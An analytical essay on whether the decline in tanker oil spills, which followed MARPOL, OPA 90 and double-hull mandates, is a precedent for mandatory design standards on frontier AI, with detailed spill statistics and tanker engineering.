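# Whether the fall in tanker oil spills is a precedent for mandatory design standards on frontier AI

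## How tankers came to be regulated, and the argument from tankers to AI

Oil tankers are ships that carry crude oil and refined products in bulk. Since the late 1960s governments have regulated, by treaty and national law, how shipowners build and run them and who pays when they spill. Spills have become rare, and those of seven tonnes or more have fallen by over 90% since the 1970s, according to *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026) from ITOPF, a non-profit body that advises on spills on behalf of shipowners and their insurers. Like oil transport, frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) crosses borders easily and can harm people who aren't its customers. If rules about steel and tank layout made oil transport safer, rules about how firms train and release AI models might make AI safer too.

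### How oil moves by sea and how it gets into the water

A tanker loads at an oil terminal, unloads near a refinery and returns empty. Tankers carry about 2,900 million tonnes of oil a year, according to the *MARPOL Annex I* page of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The ships grew quickly in size after 1945. *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), a National Research Council study for the US Coast Guard, reports that one cargo tank on a large tanker could by then hold more than twice as much oil as an entire tanker from the Second World War.

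Some of this oil is spilled accidentally, meaning that nobody intended to lose it, through events such as collision, grounding, fire or structural failure. A hose that bursts during routine loading also counts. Collisions and groundings are the most common causes in ITOPF's data, and half of the spills above 700 tonnes happened while the ship was under way in open water. Equipment failures account for about half of the medium-sized spills (7 to 700 tonnes) of known cause that happen during loading or unloading.

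Crews also used to put oil in the sea on purpose, through operational discharges, which are the oily water pumped overboard during routine ballasting and tank cleaning. An empty tanker rides too high to handle safely, so it takes on sea water as ballast. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) describes how, after a delivery, crews filled some of the cargo tanks with ballast and washed out the others with sea water. About 0.4% of the cargo, some 400 tons on an average ship, still clung to the tank walls and mixed with the water. Captains pumped the mixture out before they reached port because that was the cheapest way to get rid of it. Few ports could take it ashore, according to Baird Maritime's *What life was like before MARPOL*. Across the fleet, the discharges came to a million tons or more a year. Mitchell puts that at about twice what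 accidents released, though only around a quarter of the oil pollution from all sources.

ITOPF counts accidental spills only. The fall of 90% therefore concerns what was, on Mitchell's figures, the smaller of the two routes.

### Five wrecks and the rules that followed

When the *Torrey Canyon* sailed for Wales in 1967, the only treaty in force on oil from ships was the OILPOL convention of 1954, according to Baird Maritime's *Oil on troubled waters*. On 18 March the tanker struck the Seven Stones reef, between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End, and lost its whole cargo of about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil. Oil reached more than 120 miles of the Cornish coast and 50 miles of Brittany. i-law's *International Maritime Conventions Volume III* begins the history of the Intervention Convention of 1969 with this wreck. *Economic Analysis of Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (Faure and Wang,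 2006) also traces two compensation treaties to the wreck, the Civil Liability Convention of 1969 and the Fund Convention of 1971. The wreck also prompted international work on tanker design that contributed to MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, which governments adopted in 1973.

The 1973 MARPOL treaty was not yet in force when a run of tanker accidents occurred in 1976 and 1977. IMO's *History of MARPOL* gives those accidents as the reason for the Protocol of 1978, which came out of a conference that February and absorbed the 1973 treaty. According to an account published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, the conference's requirements included crude oil washing (cleaning cargo tanks with crude oil instead of sea water) and segregated ballast tanks (tanks that hold only ballast water) on much smaller ships than the 1973 text had covered.

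The *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany on 16 March, a month after the conference, so the wreck could not have prompted the 1978 Protocol. ITOPF's *AMOCO CADIZ, France, 1978* records a steering failure, 223,000 tonnes of crude lost and 320 km of contaminated coast. The wreck's effect was on compensation. Faure and Wang report that it showed the existing limits on payment to be too low and led to proposals to amend the treaties. MARPOL took effect in 1983.

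The *Exxon Valdez* grounded in Prince William Sound, Alaska, in March 1989 and spilled more than 11 million gallons, about 37,000 tonnes. The United States had stayed out of the compensation treaties, and in August 1990 Congress passed its own Oil Pollution Act (OPA 90), which raised liability for spills and phased out single-hull tankers in US waters. Their replacements had to have a double hull, an outer and an inner hull with a space between them that carries no cargo. The act also covered foreign ships, and the National Research Council describes its effect as worldwide. In 1992 IMO's members amended MARPOL to require double hulls, or an equivalent, on new tankers everywhere.

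Two wrecks off Europe then shortened the timetable for old ships. The *Erika* sank off France in December 1999, and in April 2001 IMO's members adopted a faster phase-out of single hulls, which Transport Canada describes as a move towards the American requirements. The *Prestige* sank off Galicia in November 2002. It was carrying 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, according to the shipowners' insurer Steamship Mutual (2003), and spilled 63,000 tonnes by ITOPF's count. Spain at first passed its own law to keep such ships out. In December 2003 IMO's members sped up the phase-out again and barred most single-hull tankers from carrying heavy oil. A Supplementary Fund for compensation was agreed the same year. The last American deadline for single hulls was 1 January 2015, according to the US ocean agency NOAA (2014), nearly 26 years after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

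A spill's size did not reliably predict its legal consequences. The *Exxon Valdez* ranks 36th on ITOPF's list of major spills. The largest, the *Atlantic Empress*, lost 287,000 tonnes off Tobago in 1979 and is rarely mentioned in histories of the rules. Whether oil reached a rich country's shore seems to have mattered more than how much was spilled. New rules followed wrecks, but that does not prove the rules made wrecks rarer. Shipowners, insurers and oil companies knew about the same wrecks as legislators and may have improved safety on their own.

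### Where a rule could apply to a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, a developer runs text, code and images through it on thousands of specialised chips and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The developer then deploys it, either by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access, or by publishing them for anyone to download. A rule could apply before a large training run begins (for example, a duty to register the run or secure the data centre), at tests during training, at the decision to release, or in service, when the developer can still filter requests and watch for misuse. A developer that publishes the weights largely gives up control in service, because no one can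 recall a downloaded file. Testing before release can miss dangerous abilities, which can turn up unexpectedly. The law review article *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites OpenAI's internal testing of GPT-4, which missed numerous capabilities that emerged after release.

People also disagree about what the law should regulate. Some want it to regulate AI models, and others want it to regulate their uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reject both and argue that it should regulate large developers. Models, uses and developers correspond to ships, voyages and owners, and tanker law has rules for all three.

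### Design, performance and management-based standards

A design standard requires a product to have a particular physical or technical feature. The double-hull amendment is the clearest example. According to IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers* page, it applies to tankers of 5,000 deadweight tons or more (a measure of the weight a ship can carry) ordered after 6 July 1993. An AI counterpart might require every frontier model on sale to run behind a separate program that screens requests about biological weapons. The developer would have to install the screen even if it believed the model was harmless without one.

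Under a performance standard, the regulator sets a result and leaves the means open. MARPOL, for example, limits the oil in discharged bilge water, the dirty water that collects at the bottom of a ship, to 15 parts per million. The limit fixes only how clean the water must be, although owners have to meet it with filtering equipment of an approved design. For AI, a regulator could cap the share of dangerous requests that a model answers usefully in a fixed test, and let the developer choose how to meet the cap.

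A management-based standard requires a firm to assess its own risks, plan for them and document what it does. OPA 90's provisions on spill response planning are management-based, and a law that made developers write a safety case before each release would be too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. The regulator can require a safety case and criticise it, but the firm chooses the argument.

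Some rules combine design and performance standards. The double-hull amendment lets owners use another design if IMO approves it, which makes it partly a performance standard. OPA 90 has a similar clause for any system as effective as a double hull, but the US government had approved none by 1998, so in practice the act worked as a design standard.

Writers on AI use "safety standard" even more loosely. The online essay *Safety standards* defines one as a triggering condition, meant to track the properties of an AI system, together with obligations of any kind that a lab must meet once the condition holds. The trigger is harder to borrow from shipping than the obligations are, because a shipyard knows a tanker's deadweight and order date before construction starts, whereas a lab has to test a model to find out whether it can, for instance, copy itself and keep running without human help.

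### What "precedent" can mean

Someone who calls the tanker record a precedent for AI may be making any of three claims, which require very different amounts of evidence.

One argument from tankers to AI is that such regulation is possible. Governments imposed an expensive physical requirement on an international industry, over the objections of most shipping states, and the oil trade continued. A single case is enough to refute the claim that nobody can do this, so it hardly matters how closely oil resembles software.

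A stronger claim is that a particular mechanism of tanker regulation would also work for AI. Suppose that double hulls spread because the United States closed its waters to ships without them and owners wanted the American trade. For the same mechanism to work on AI, a country would need some form of access to withhold, developers would have to want that access enough to comply, and officials would need a way to identify compliant models. Mechanisms may also transfer separately, so inspection might work for AI even if compulsory insurance did not.

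The boldest argument from tankers is that good rules might cut harm from AI by roughly nine-tenths, because tanker spills fell by that much. Even if rules worked by the same mechanism in both cases, this would follow only if the starting level of harm, the room for improvement and the share of the fall due to the rules were also comparable. None of these is known for AI.

### The argument in six premises

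No one appears to have published the tanker argument about AI, though there are many similar arguments from other industries. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) comes closest. It presents the IMO and its aviation counterpart as guides for governing AI, but cautions against simply copying them. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* draws lessons from the safety laws of the industrial era. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as a model for making AI developers pay for disasters, and Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, adds vaccine injuries and financial crises. The tanker argument therefore has to be constructed, and it would run roughly as follows.

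1. Accidental spills from tankers fell greatly.
2. The rules caused much of the fall.
3. Mandated design added something that liability and markets would not have produced.
4. Frontier AI has features that a rule can specify and an inspector can check, as with a hull.
5. Regulators can observe the results well enough to correct the rules.
6. A standard can bind across countries.

The conclusion is that a similar mix of design standards, liability and control over access could reduce the harm from training and deploying frontier models. Most of the listed premises are unnecessary for showing only that such regulation is possible. Showing that a mechanism would transfer from tankers to AI requires nearly all of them, and estimating the size of the effect requires all of them and also that the two cases be comparable.

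Hardly anyone disputes that spills fell, but there is less agreement on why. IMO credits MARPOL along with compulsory traffic lanes and international standards for training crews. ITOPF attributes the reduction to change within the shipping industry, supported by governments. The National Research Council had trouble isolating the effect of the double-hull mandate, even with the Coast Guard's records. OPA 90 had changed liability, manning and spill planning as well as hulls, and oil companies and ship surveyors were tightening their own inspections at the same time. The Council also had too few incidents to judge by, so it compared ship designs analytically instead.

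The premise about mandated design is a claim about what would have happened without the mandate. Faure and Wang support it with the theory that strict liability, a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault, encourages prevention only as far as the owner has assets to lose, so a regulator has to make up the shortfall when a spill could cost more than the owner is worth. Mitchell's example is segregated ballast tanks, which added $5 million to the price of a tanker and brought its owner no economic benefit. Owners seem unlikely to have installed them without a mandate. The case is less clear for double hulls, since the National Research Council also found that shipping firms revised their operations with OPA 90's liability provisions particularly in mind, and fear of a ruinous claim might have led some owners to choose double hulls anyway. The choice between regulation and liability also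 arises for AI. Lawfare discusses safety standards and licensing, which apply before any harm, alongside tort law, which makes firms pay afterwards, and notes that regulating in advance is controversial.

The comparison with a hull holds only if an inspector can verify that an AI system has the required feature and the feature reliably reduces harm. A surveyor can see a second hull, and anyone can understand why a gap between the cargo and the rocks helps. An AI rule could easily meet the first condition but not the second, for example by requiring a filter that any determined user can bypass with prompts. If Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that regulation should target the developer, inspectors may need to examine a company's conduct, and the argument from tankers would then support management-based standards better than design standards.

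Oil on a beach is visible, and ITOPF holds data on more than 10,000 spills, whereas Tran expects disputes over what should count as an "AI incident". Tanker regulators also repeatedly corrected their rules after a wreck, which was workable because no single wreck was beyond recovery. According to Tran, AI could cause some harms that would overwhelm any one state, and a regulator who waited for one of those before correcting the rules would be too late.

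OPA 90 also applied to foreign-flagged tankers, which made up more than 90% of those calling at US ports in the 1990s. A worldwide rule followed within two years. There are proposals for an international AI body, including one in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). A tanker has to enter a port to deliver its cargo, but an AI developer can serve customers abroad over a network, and anyone can copy published weights.

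## How far tanker spills fell, and how the fall is measured

Most published claims about the decline in tanker spills rest on records kept by ITOPF, formerly the International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation. Most of its income still comes from dues that insurers pay on shipowners' behalf, according to its handbook (ITOPF, 2025). Shipowners, energy companies and insurers all have representatives on its board, so the industry is recording its own spills. A large spill would be hard to hide, but outsiders can't audit the smaller ones, because ITOPF doesn't open its database or name ships whose spills aren't already public.

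### What ITOPF counts

ITOPF gathers its data from the shipping press, owners, insurers and its own staff, who have attended around 870 shipping incidents since 1968. It sorts spills into small (under 7 tonnes, or about 50 barrels), medium (7 to 700 tonnes) and large (over 700 tonnes). Small spills make up more than 80% of the records, but ITOPF leaves them out of its trends because the reports are too incomplete. Small spills add little to the recorded tonnage. Even 10,000 spills of seven tonnes each would total 70,000 tonnes, about 1% of the 5.9 million tonnes tankers have lost since 1970.

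The amount spilled includes oil that burns or stays inside a sunken wreck, so it measures what ships lose and is only a loose guide to the damage. The second-largest spill on the list, 260,000 tonnes from the *ABT Summer* in 1991, happened 700 nautical miles off Angola. The *Hebei Spirit* ranks 132nd, with 11,000 tonnes spilled in 2007, but it polluted the South Korean coast.

ITOPF's data covers tankers, oil barges and a few similar vessels. Our World in Data's *Track oil spills from tankers since the 1970s* notes that this excludes fuel spilled by other ships, as well as oil from pipelines and from platforms such as the Deepwater Horizon. The data also excludes operational discharges, so it can't show whether MARPOL's limits on discharges worked.

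ITOPF also excludes acts of war, and its latest annual count covers only spills with confirmed volumes. Both exclusions could greatly affect the 2026 figure. The *Caroline Bezengi*, an old tanker carrying about 800,000 barrels of Russian crude, suffered an explosion off Yemen on 8 June and ran onto an Omani island on 30 June. No government has stated a conclusion about the cause, according to *Who pays for a shadow fleet oil spill?* (Gehrke, 2026). But *Oil Spill From Grounded Shadow Fleet Tanker Could Rival Exxon Valdez* (gCaptain, 2026) reports that the IOPC Funds, the intergovernmental body that compensates victims of tanker spills, said the incident was being treated as an act of war. By late October the leak had apparently stopped with some of the cargo still aboard, according to *Caroline Bezengi Oil Leaks Off Oman Have Been Halted* (The Maritime Executive, 2026), and it is still unclear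 how much escaped. The full cargo weighed roughly 110,000 tonnes, more than twice what ITOPF recorded as spilled from all tankers from 2020 to 2025. This one wreck could dominate the decade's total or add nothing to it, depending on how much oil was lost and whether ITOPF also treats the explosion as an act of war.

Iran and the United States have also been attacking tankers and other ships in and around the Gulf. *Two Slicks Appear in Gulf as Huge Oil Spill off Oman Threatens Disaster* (Tabrizy, Cartier and Saul, 2026) describes a slick off Qeshm Island that probably came from a dry bulk carrier hit by a projectile. ITOPF would exclude it both because the ship was not a tanker and because the cause was apparently an attack. *Nobody's Oil* (Karat, 2026), a blog post, cites a Greenpeace count of more than 609 possible slicks in the region since February, some overlapping, and adds that nobody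 can estimate the volume.

An ordinary accident can also be hard to classify. In November 2026 the *Med Emre* capsized off Ibiza with up to 7,000 tonnes of diesel aboard, and rescuers said that a small slick had disappeared, according to The Straits Times' *Spain races to stop oil spill after ship capsizes off Ibiza* (2026). The final amount spilled could be anything from a few tonnes to the whole cargo, and a spill of the whole cargo would equal the average yearly loss from all tankers so far this decade.

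Leaving out spills caused by war makes sense when testing tanker rules, which exist to prevent accidents, but is less suitable for measuring how much oil tankers put into the sea.

### The fall by decade

The table gives ITOPF's figures for spills of seven tonnes and over. The mean size is the tonnage divided by the number of spills.

| Period | Medium spills | Large spills | All | Spills per year | Tonnes lost | Mean size (tonnes) |
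|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 543 | 245 | 788 | 78.8 | 3,195,000 | 4,050 |
| 1980s | 360 | 94 | 454 | 45.4 | 1,175,000 | 2,590 |
| 1990s | 281 | 77 | 358 | 35.8 | 1,134,000 | 3,170 |
| 2000s | 149 | 32 | 181 | 18.1 | 196,000 | 1,080 |
| 2010s | 45 | 18 | 63 | 6.3 | 164,000 | 2,600 |
| 2020–2025 | 29 | 14 | 43 | 7.2 | 42,000 | 980 |

The tanker argument's first premise, that accidental spills fell greatly, is well supported. Between the 1970s and the 2010s, the number of spills fell by 92% and the tonnage of oil spilled by 95%. The number of spills probably fell slightly more than that, because many medium spills from the early 1970s must have gone unreported. ITOPF recorded 29 large spills and only seven medium ones for 1970, but about three medium spills for every large one over the whole period. The count of large spills is more reliable, and it fell by 93%.

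Meanwhile, the amount of oil shipped by sea has grown in most years since the 1970s, apart from a dip in the early 1980s, according to ITOPF's comparison with United Nations data. GRID-Arendal's *Seaborne oil trade and tanker spills* also describes considerable growth since the mid-1970s. The number of spills per tonne carried has therefore fallen further than the number of spills. If trade had doubled, a 92% fall in the number of spills would be a 96% fall per tonne carried.

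ITOPF also reports that more than 99.99% of the oil now sent by sea arrives safely. This figure is correct but a poor measure of progress, because 99.989% of today's 2,900 million tonnes would arrive even if tankers still lost 320,000 tonnes a year, their 1970s average. The loss rate, about 2.4 tonnes per million carried so far in the 2020s, is more informative.

### Fewer spills or smaller spills

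Total tonnage is the number of spills multiplied by their mean size, so a fall in either reduces it. Between the 1990s and the 2000s, the number fell to 51% of its earlier level (from 358 to 181) and the mean size to 34% (from about 3,170 tonnes to 1,080). Total tonnage therefore fell to 17%, from 1,134,000 to 196,000. Tankers would have spilled about 573,000 tonnes in the 2000s if only the number had changed, and about 388,000 if only the mean size had.

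Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, so the fall can be divided between them in proportion to their logarithms. The logarithm of the first ratio is about −0.68 and that of the second about −1.07. By this measure, smaller spills account for 61% of the fall and fewer spills for 39%.

That split depends heavily on two ships, though, the *ABT Summer* and the *Haven*, which together lost 404,000 tonnes of oil in 1991. Without them, the mean spill for the 1990s drops to about 2,050 tonnes, and fewer spills and smaller spills each account for about half of the fall.

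The *Sanchi* has an even larger effect on the 2010s. In January 2018 this tanker collided with a freighter about 160 nautical miles off Shanghai. ITOPF's *Considering condensate* gives its cargo as 111,388 tonnes of condensate, a very light oil. ITOPF puts the loss at 113,000 tonnes, 69% of the decade's total. With the *Sanchi* included, the mean spill of the 2010s was 2,600 tonnes, more than double the mean of the 2000s. Without it, the mean was about 820 tonnes, a quarter lower than in the 2000s. The drop in the number of spills accounts for 85% of the fall in tonnage from the 1970s to the 2010s with the *Sanchi* included, and 61% without it.

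Even the size of that spill is uncertain. Cedre's *MT Sanchi*, from a French centre that studies water pollution accidents, gives a maximum of 136,000 tonnes of condensate plus fuel oil. The gap between the two estimates is larger than the total ITOPF recorded for any year from 2020 to 2025. Cedre also lists the ship as a double-hull tanker built in 2008, so the largest tanker spill since 1991 came from a modern type of ship. ITOPF judges that the *Sanchi* did much less environmental harm than some crude oil spills of similar size.

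The number of spills can also fall without a fall in the number of accidents. If a tanker strikes a rock and its cargo tanks stay intact, ITOPF counts no spill, just as if the ship had missed the rock. Better hulls and better navigation can therefore both reduce the count. Better hulls can even raise the mean spill size, if they prevent small spills and leave only the worst accidents in the data.

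### Why a yearly total is a poor score

Ten spills in each decade accounted for 73% of the oil lost in the 1990s, 75% in the 2000s and 91% in the 2010s. That is about one ship a year, so a year's total depends mostly on whether one of those ships happened to sink that year. Between 1990 and 1991, the number of spills fell from 64 to 37, but the oil lost rose sevenfold, from 61,000 tonnes to 431,000. Whether tankers seemed to get safer that year therefore depends on which measure is used. In 2018 the loss jumped from 7,000 tonnes to 116,000, although there was only one more spill than the year before.

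One way to keep a few huge spills from dominating the average is to exclude the ten largest from each decade. The remaining spills averaged roughly 880 tonnes in the 1990s, 290 in the 2000s and 280 in the 2010s, which suggests that ordinary spills got smaller around the turn of the century and then stayed about the same size. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because ten spills were 3% of all spills in the 1990s and 16% in the 2010s. It also leaves out most of the oil, and a regulator can hardly ignore the worst accidents because they make the average vary so much.

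Counting spills gives a steadier measure, but a loss of eight tonnes counts the same as a loss of 200,000. The number of large spills is a reasonable compromise over a decade or more, though in a single year it is too small to be much use. There were six large spills in 2024, the most since 1997, yet the total spilled that year was only about 10,000 tonnes.

### The flat count since 2010

The yearly average has stopped falling. It was 6.3 spills in the 2010s and has been 7.2 so far in the 2020s, a difference well within what chance would produce. At a constant rate of 6.6 spills a year across both periods, we would expect about 40 spills in the six years of the 2020s so far. There were 43, and random variation alone would typically move the count by about five.

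Part of the explanation may be that some kinds of accident have become rare while others persist. Groundings caused 30% of spills in the 1970s but only 8% since 2010. Collisions, including those with fixed objects, now cause about 36%, and about a third of the spills so far in the 2020s came mainly from extreme weather and human error. Better reporting of medium spills could also be hiding a slight improvement. So could longer voyages, which give ships more time to have an accident. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, reports that oil volumes have recently been flat but routes have become longer. Ageing tankers with obscure owners, like the *Caroline Bezengi*, might be making the fleet less safe. Outsiders can't easily test that, because ITOPF doesn't publish a full list of the ships.

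When spills are rare, it is also hard to tell whether a new rule is working. Suppose that spills occur independently at a steady rate, so that yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution (the variance equals the mean), and that a rule cuts the rate by a quarter. Starting from 79 spills a year, as in the 1970s, the difference would be twice its standard error after about a year and a half of data on each side of the change. Starting from seven a year, that would take 16 years on each side. Actual counts in the 1970s varied more than this model allows, so regulators then would have needed more than a year and a half, but the contrast is still large. The premise that regulators can observe results well enough to correct their rules was therefore much easier to satisfy when spills were frequent.

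### How much of the fall came before double hulls

The double-hull rules date from 1990 and 1992, so they cannot explain any fall in spills during the 1980s, and they had only begun to change the fleet in the 1990s.

Much of the improvement had already happened by then. Large spills fell from 24.5 a year in the 1970s to 9.4 in the 1980s, which is two-thirds of the total drop to the 2010s. The share is also two-thirds for tonnage spilled, but a little under half for all spills of seven tonnes and over.

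In percentage terms, more of the fall came after the mandates. The number of large spills fell by 62% between the 1970s and the 1980s and then by 77% between the 1990s and the 2010s. The tonnage spilled hardly changed from the 1980s to the 1990s, then dropped by 83% in the 2000s. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, dates the significant drop in spills from the 1990s onwards and says double hulls and other changes helped. That fits the later percentages but leaves out the fall in the 1980s. Both sceptics and supporters of double hulls can cite ITOPF's figures accurately, sceptics for the number of large spills avoided before 1990 and supporters for the rate of improvement afterwards.

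The sharpest drop took three years, from 32 large spills in 1979 to 13 in 1980, seven in 1981 and four in 1982. The oil trade was shrinking at the time, and MARPOL did not take effect until 1983, when the number rose back to 13.

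## What tanker design standards require and how well they work

The design rules governments wrote into MARPOL in 1973 and 1978 were mainly aimed at operational discharges. The double hull came later, to limit accidental spills. Its effect depends heavily on how the rest of the ship is laid out, and economists have doubted that it was worth the money.

### How the equipment keeps oil in the ship

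Segregated ballast tanks prevent operational discharges by keeping ballast water away from oil, so the crew can pump it back into the sea clean. According to the National Research Council's *Tanker Spills* (1991), the tanks must be large enough for the empty ship to sit at least 2 metres plus 2% of its length deep in the water, or 8 metres for a 300-metre tanker. Crews may put extra ballast in cargo tanks only in severe weather, and must then treat the water before discharging it.

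Crude oil washing uses crude to dissolve the sludge that clings to the tank walls, and the residue goes ashore with the rest of the cargo. MARPOL required crude oil washing equipment on new crude carriers, and many existing tankers had to fit either that or segregated ballast. The Council notes that no earlier treaty had imposed such equipment on ships already in service.

Neither technology stops oil escaping from a torn hull, and segregated ballast could make the spill from a grounding larger. The ballast tanks took up room, so designers made hulls deeper to carry the same cargo, and the oil stood higher above the waterline. When a rock opens the bottom of a full tank, oil runs out until the pressure of the remaining column matches that of the sea outside, so a taller column loses more. The Council cites a 1973 US Coast Guard comparison in which expected outflow from groundings rose by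 up to 90% in many designs with segregated ballast. MARPOL's drafters knew of the problem and required builders to place the ballast tanks along part of the sides and bottom, where they would partly shield the cargo.

A double hull extends that shield around all the cargo tanks. The crew fills the gap between the inner and outer plates with ballast on the empty voyage and leaves it empty when the ship is loaded, so it also serves as segregated ballast space. In an accident the outer plates tear and the sea floods the gap, but the cargo stays in place unless the rock or the other ship's bow reaches the inner plates. Double hulls work best at low speeds because the gap is narrow for such a large vessel. Under the rules in force in 1991, a double bottom had to be 2 metres deep or one-fifteenth of the ship's width, whichever was less, which meant 2 metres on a ship 45 metres wide and 1.6 metres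 on one 24 metres wide.

Double hulls also benefit owners. Most of the ship's framing sits in the gap between the hulls, so the cargo tanks are smooth, drain faster and need less washing. The mandate covers only tankers and tank barges. Container ships and cruise ships still have single hulls, as gCaptain's *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers* points out, although they carry much less oil.

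### When double hulls became compulsory

OPA 90 requires a double hull on any tanker trading to the United States that was ordered after 30 June 1990 or delivered after 1 January 1994. Older single-hull ships lost access in stages, depending on age and size. The first compulsory retirements came in 1995, too late to explain the drop in American spills between 1991 and 1995. The National Academies, the Council's parent body, acknowledge this in the summary of the 1998 study. The last ordinary deadline was 1 January 2010, or 2015 for ships with a double bottom or double sides. Single-hull tankers could also continue to call until 2015 if they unloaded at a deepwater port or into smaller vessels more than 60 miles offshore.

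The 1992 amendments to MARPOL were more lenient towards existing ships, which could sail until they were 30 years old. Tankers that predated MARPOL's design rules needed extra protection to keep sailing past 25, but owners could meet that condition by loading less oil. Together with the American offshore exemption, this option meant that OPA 90's age limit had almost no effect on the largest single-hull tankers. The 1998 study projected that the last single-hull tankers would leave international trade by 2023.

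The amendments that followed the *Erika* and *Prestige* wrecks brought the final deadline for phasing out single-hull tankers forward by about eight years. In *A Review of Double Hull Tanker Oil Spill Prevention Considerations*, written for a citizens' council in Alaska, DeCola (2009) expected most of the fleet to have double hulls by 2010 and single-hull tankers above 5,000 gross tons to be gone by 2015.

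The fleet changed slowly at first. Double-hull ships made up 4% of the world's tankers in 1990 and 10% in 1994. DeCola reproduces data from Papanikolaou and colleagues (2006) on Aframax tankers, a mid-sized class of roughly 80,000 to 120,000 deadweight tons. Double-hull ships accounted for 32% of that class's operating time between 1991 and 2003 (2,122 of 6,611 ship-years). A tanker can last 25 to 30 years, so a rule for new ships alone would have taken a generation to reach the whole fleet.

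### How engineers calculate expected outflow

Few large double-hull tankers existed before 1990, so nobody could judge them by their record. Engineers estimated their expected outflow instead, which is the average loss over many simulated accidents. In the National Academies' *Design, Construction, Operation, and Maintenance of Double-Hull Vessels*, a chapter of the 1998 study, the committee used guidelines that IMO had issued in 1995. The calculation starts from statistics on where past collisions and groundings damaged ships, how far the damage extended and how deep it went. For each possible pattern of damage, engineers work out which cargo tanks would open and how much oil would escape. They then multiply each loss by its probability and add up the results:

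expected outflow = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₙVₙ

Here p is the probability of a given pattern of damage and V is the oil lost. An example with three kinds of accident shows how it works. The probabilities follow the 1991 study's assumptions, and the losses, in tonnes, are invented.

| Accident | Probability | Loss, single hull | Loss, double hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.4 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Grounding at 5 knots | 0.3 | 2,000 | 0 |
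| Grounding at 10 knots | 0.3 | 8,000 | 5,000 |

The single-hull ship's expected outflow is 1,600 + 600 + 2,400 = 4,600 tonnes. The double-hull ship's is 800 + 0 + 1,500 = 2,300 tonnes, or half as much.

The 1998 committee also calculated the probability of zero outflow and the extreme outflow, which is the average loss in the most severe cases. In the example, the double hull raises the probability of zero outflow from 0 to 30%, but it cuts the average loss in the worst 30% of accidents by only three-eighths, from 8,000 tonnes to 5,000. A design can therefore do well on one measure and less well on another.

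The method's damage statistics came from only about 60 accidents, most of them to single-hull ships, and its calculation leaves out explosions. It also gives no credit for stronger steel or a better structure. *Assessing the Environmental Performance of Tankers in Accidental Grounding and Collision* (Rawson, Crake and Brown, 1998) criticised the regulatory methods of the time for the same weakness. Every figure is for the oil spilled once an accident has happened, so a ship with half the expected outflow per accident but twice as many accidents would spill just as much.

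### Seventeen ideas for a safer tanker

The Council's 1991 committee sorted several dozen proposals into 17 broad concepts. Some were fanciful, such as a ceramic coating for the hull and a reinforced bow that would grind down rocks. The pipes, pumps and ladders in the cargo tanks would get in the way of a flexible liner, which had at first seemed attractive.

The National Research Council compared the more practical designs with a standard MARPOL tanker, which had a single hull and protectively placed ballast tanks. The table shows its main results. Outflow is a percentage of the oil the MARPOL tanker would lose in the same mix of accidents, and costs are for oil shipped in US waters.

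| Design | Outflow, small tanker | Outflow, very large tanker | Added cost, $ million a year | Cost per tonne of oil saved, typical year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double bottom | 66% | 40% | 462 | $103,000–178,000 |
| Double sides | 133% | 109% | 339 | No oil saved |
| Double hull | 56% | 29% | 712 | $134,000–216,000 |
| Smaller tanks | 72% | 64% | 430 | $159,000–205,000 |
| Hydrostatic loading | 43% | 51% | 1,080 | $251,000–292,000 |
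| Mid-deck with double sides | 47% | 28% | 872 | $161,000–218,000 |

Hydrostatic loading means carrying less oil in each tank, so that if the bottom is punctured, water flows in instead of oil flowing out. The ship doesn't need to be rebuilt, but it carries less cargo, and the method works only if the crew follows it on every voyage. Double sides did worse than the existing standard because they leave the bottom exposed, and the committee assumed that 60% of accidents would be groundings.

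These numbers are rough. Det norske Veritas, a classification society (a private body that inspects ships and certifies that they meet technical rules), calculated most of the outflow figures, but the committee used its own judgement to estimate both mid-deck figures and two of the others. The committee had no data on how fast ships were moving when they grounded, so it assumed that half were moving slowly and half were moving fast.

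The committee found no design that was best in every accident. Its chair, Henry Marcus of MIT, said that the *Exxon Valdez* had hit the reef too hard for a double hull to prevent the spill, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* (1991). A second hull might still have made the spill smaller. DeCola describes a 1989 Coast Guard study that simulated the grounding with various double bottoms added to the ship. They reduced the oil lost by 25% to 60%, but increased it by 22% to 52% in a simulated collision. The study had kept total ballast space constant, so deeper protection underneath left less at the sides.

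### Double hulls with one tank across

By 1998 the Council's committee could analyse 27 tankers that had been delivered or were under contract. It found that double-hull tankers were four to six times as likely as single-hull tankers to spill no oil in an accident, and would have a quarter to a sixth as many spills. Together, these ratios imply that a single-hull tanker keeps all its oil in about one accident in six, and a double-hull tanker in about five in six. Mean outflow from double hulls was a third to a quarter of the single-hull level, though their advantage was smaller for the largest spills.

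Some double-hull tankers did much worse than others. Large tankers usually have lengthwise walls that divide the cargo space into two or three tanks side by side. Many smaller double-hull tankers had no such walls, so each cargo tank stretched the full width of the ship. If another vessel broke through the side, oil could drain from the full width instead of half. These ships had about twice the mean outflow of double-hull tankers with a wall down the middle. Ships with one tank across throughout also did worse on extreme outflow than single-hull tankers, including those that predated MARPOL.

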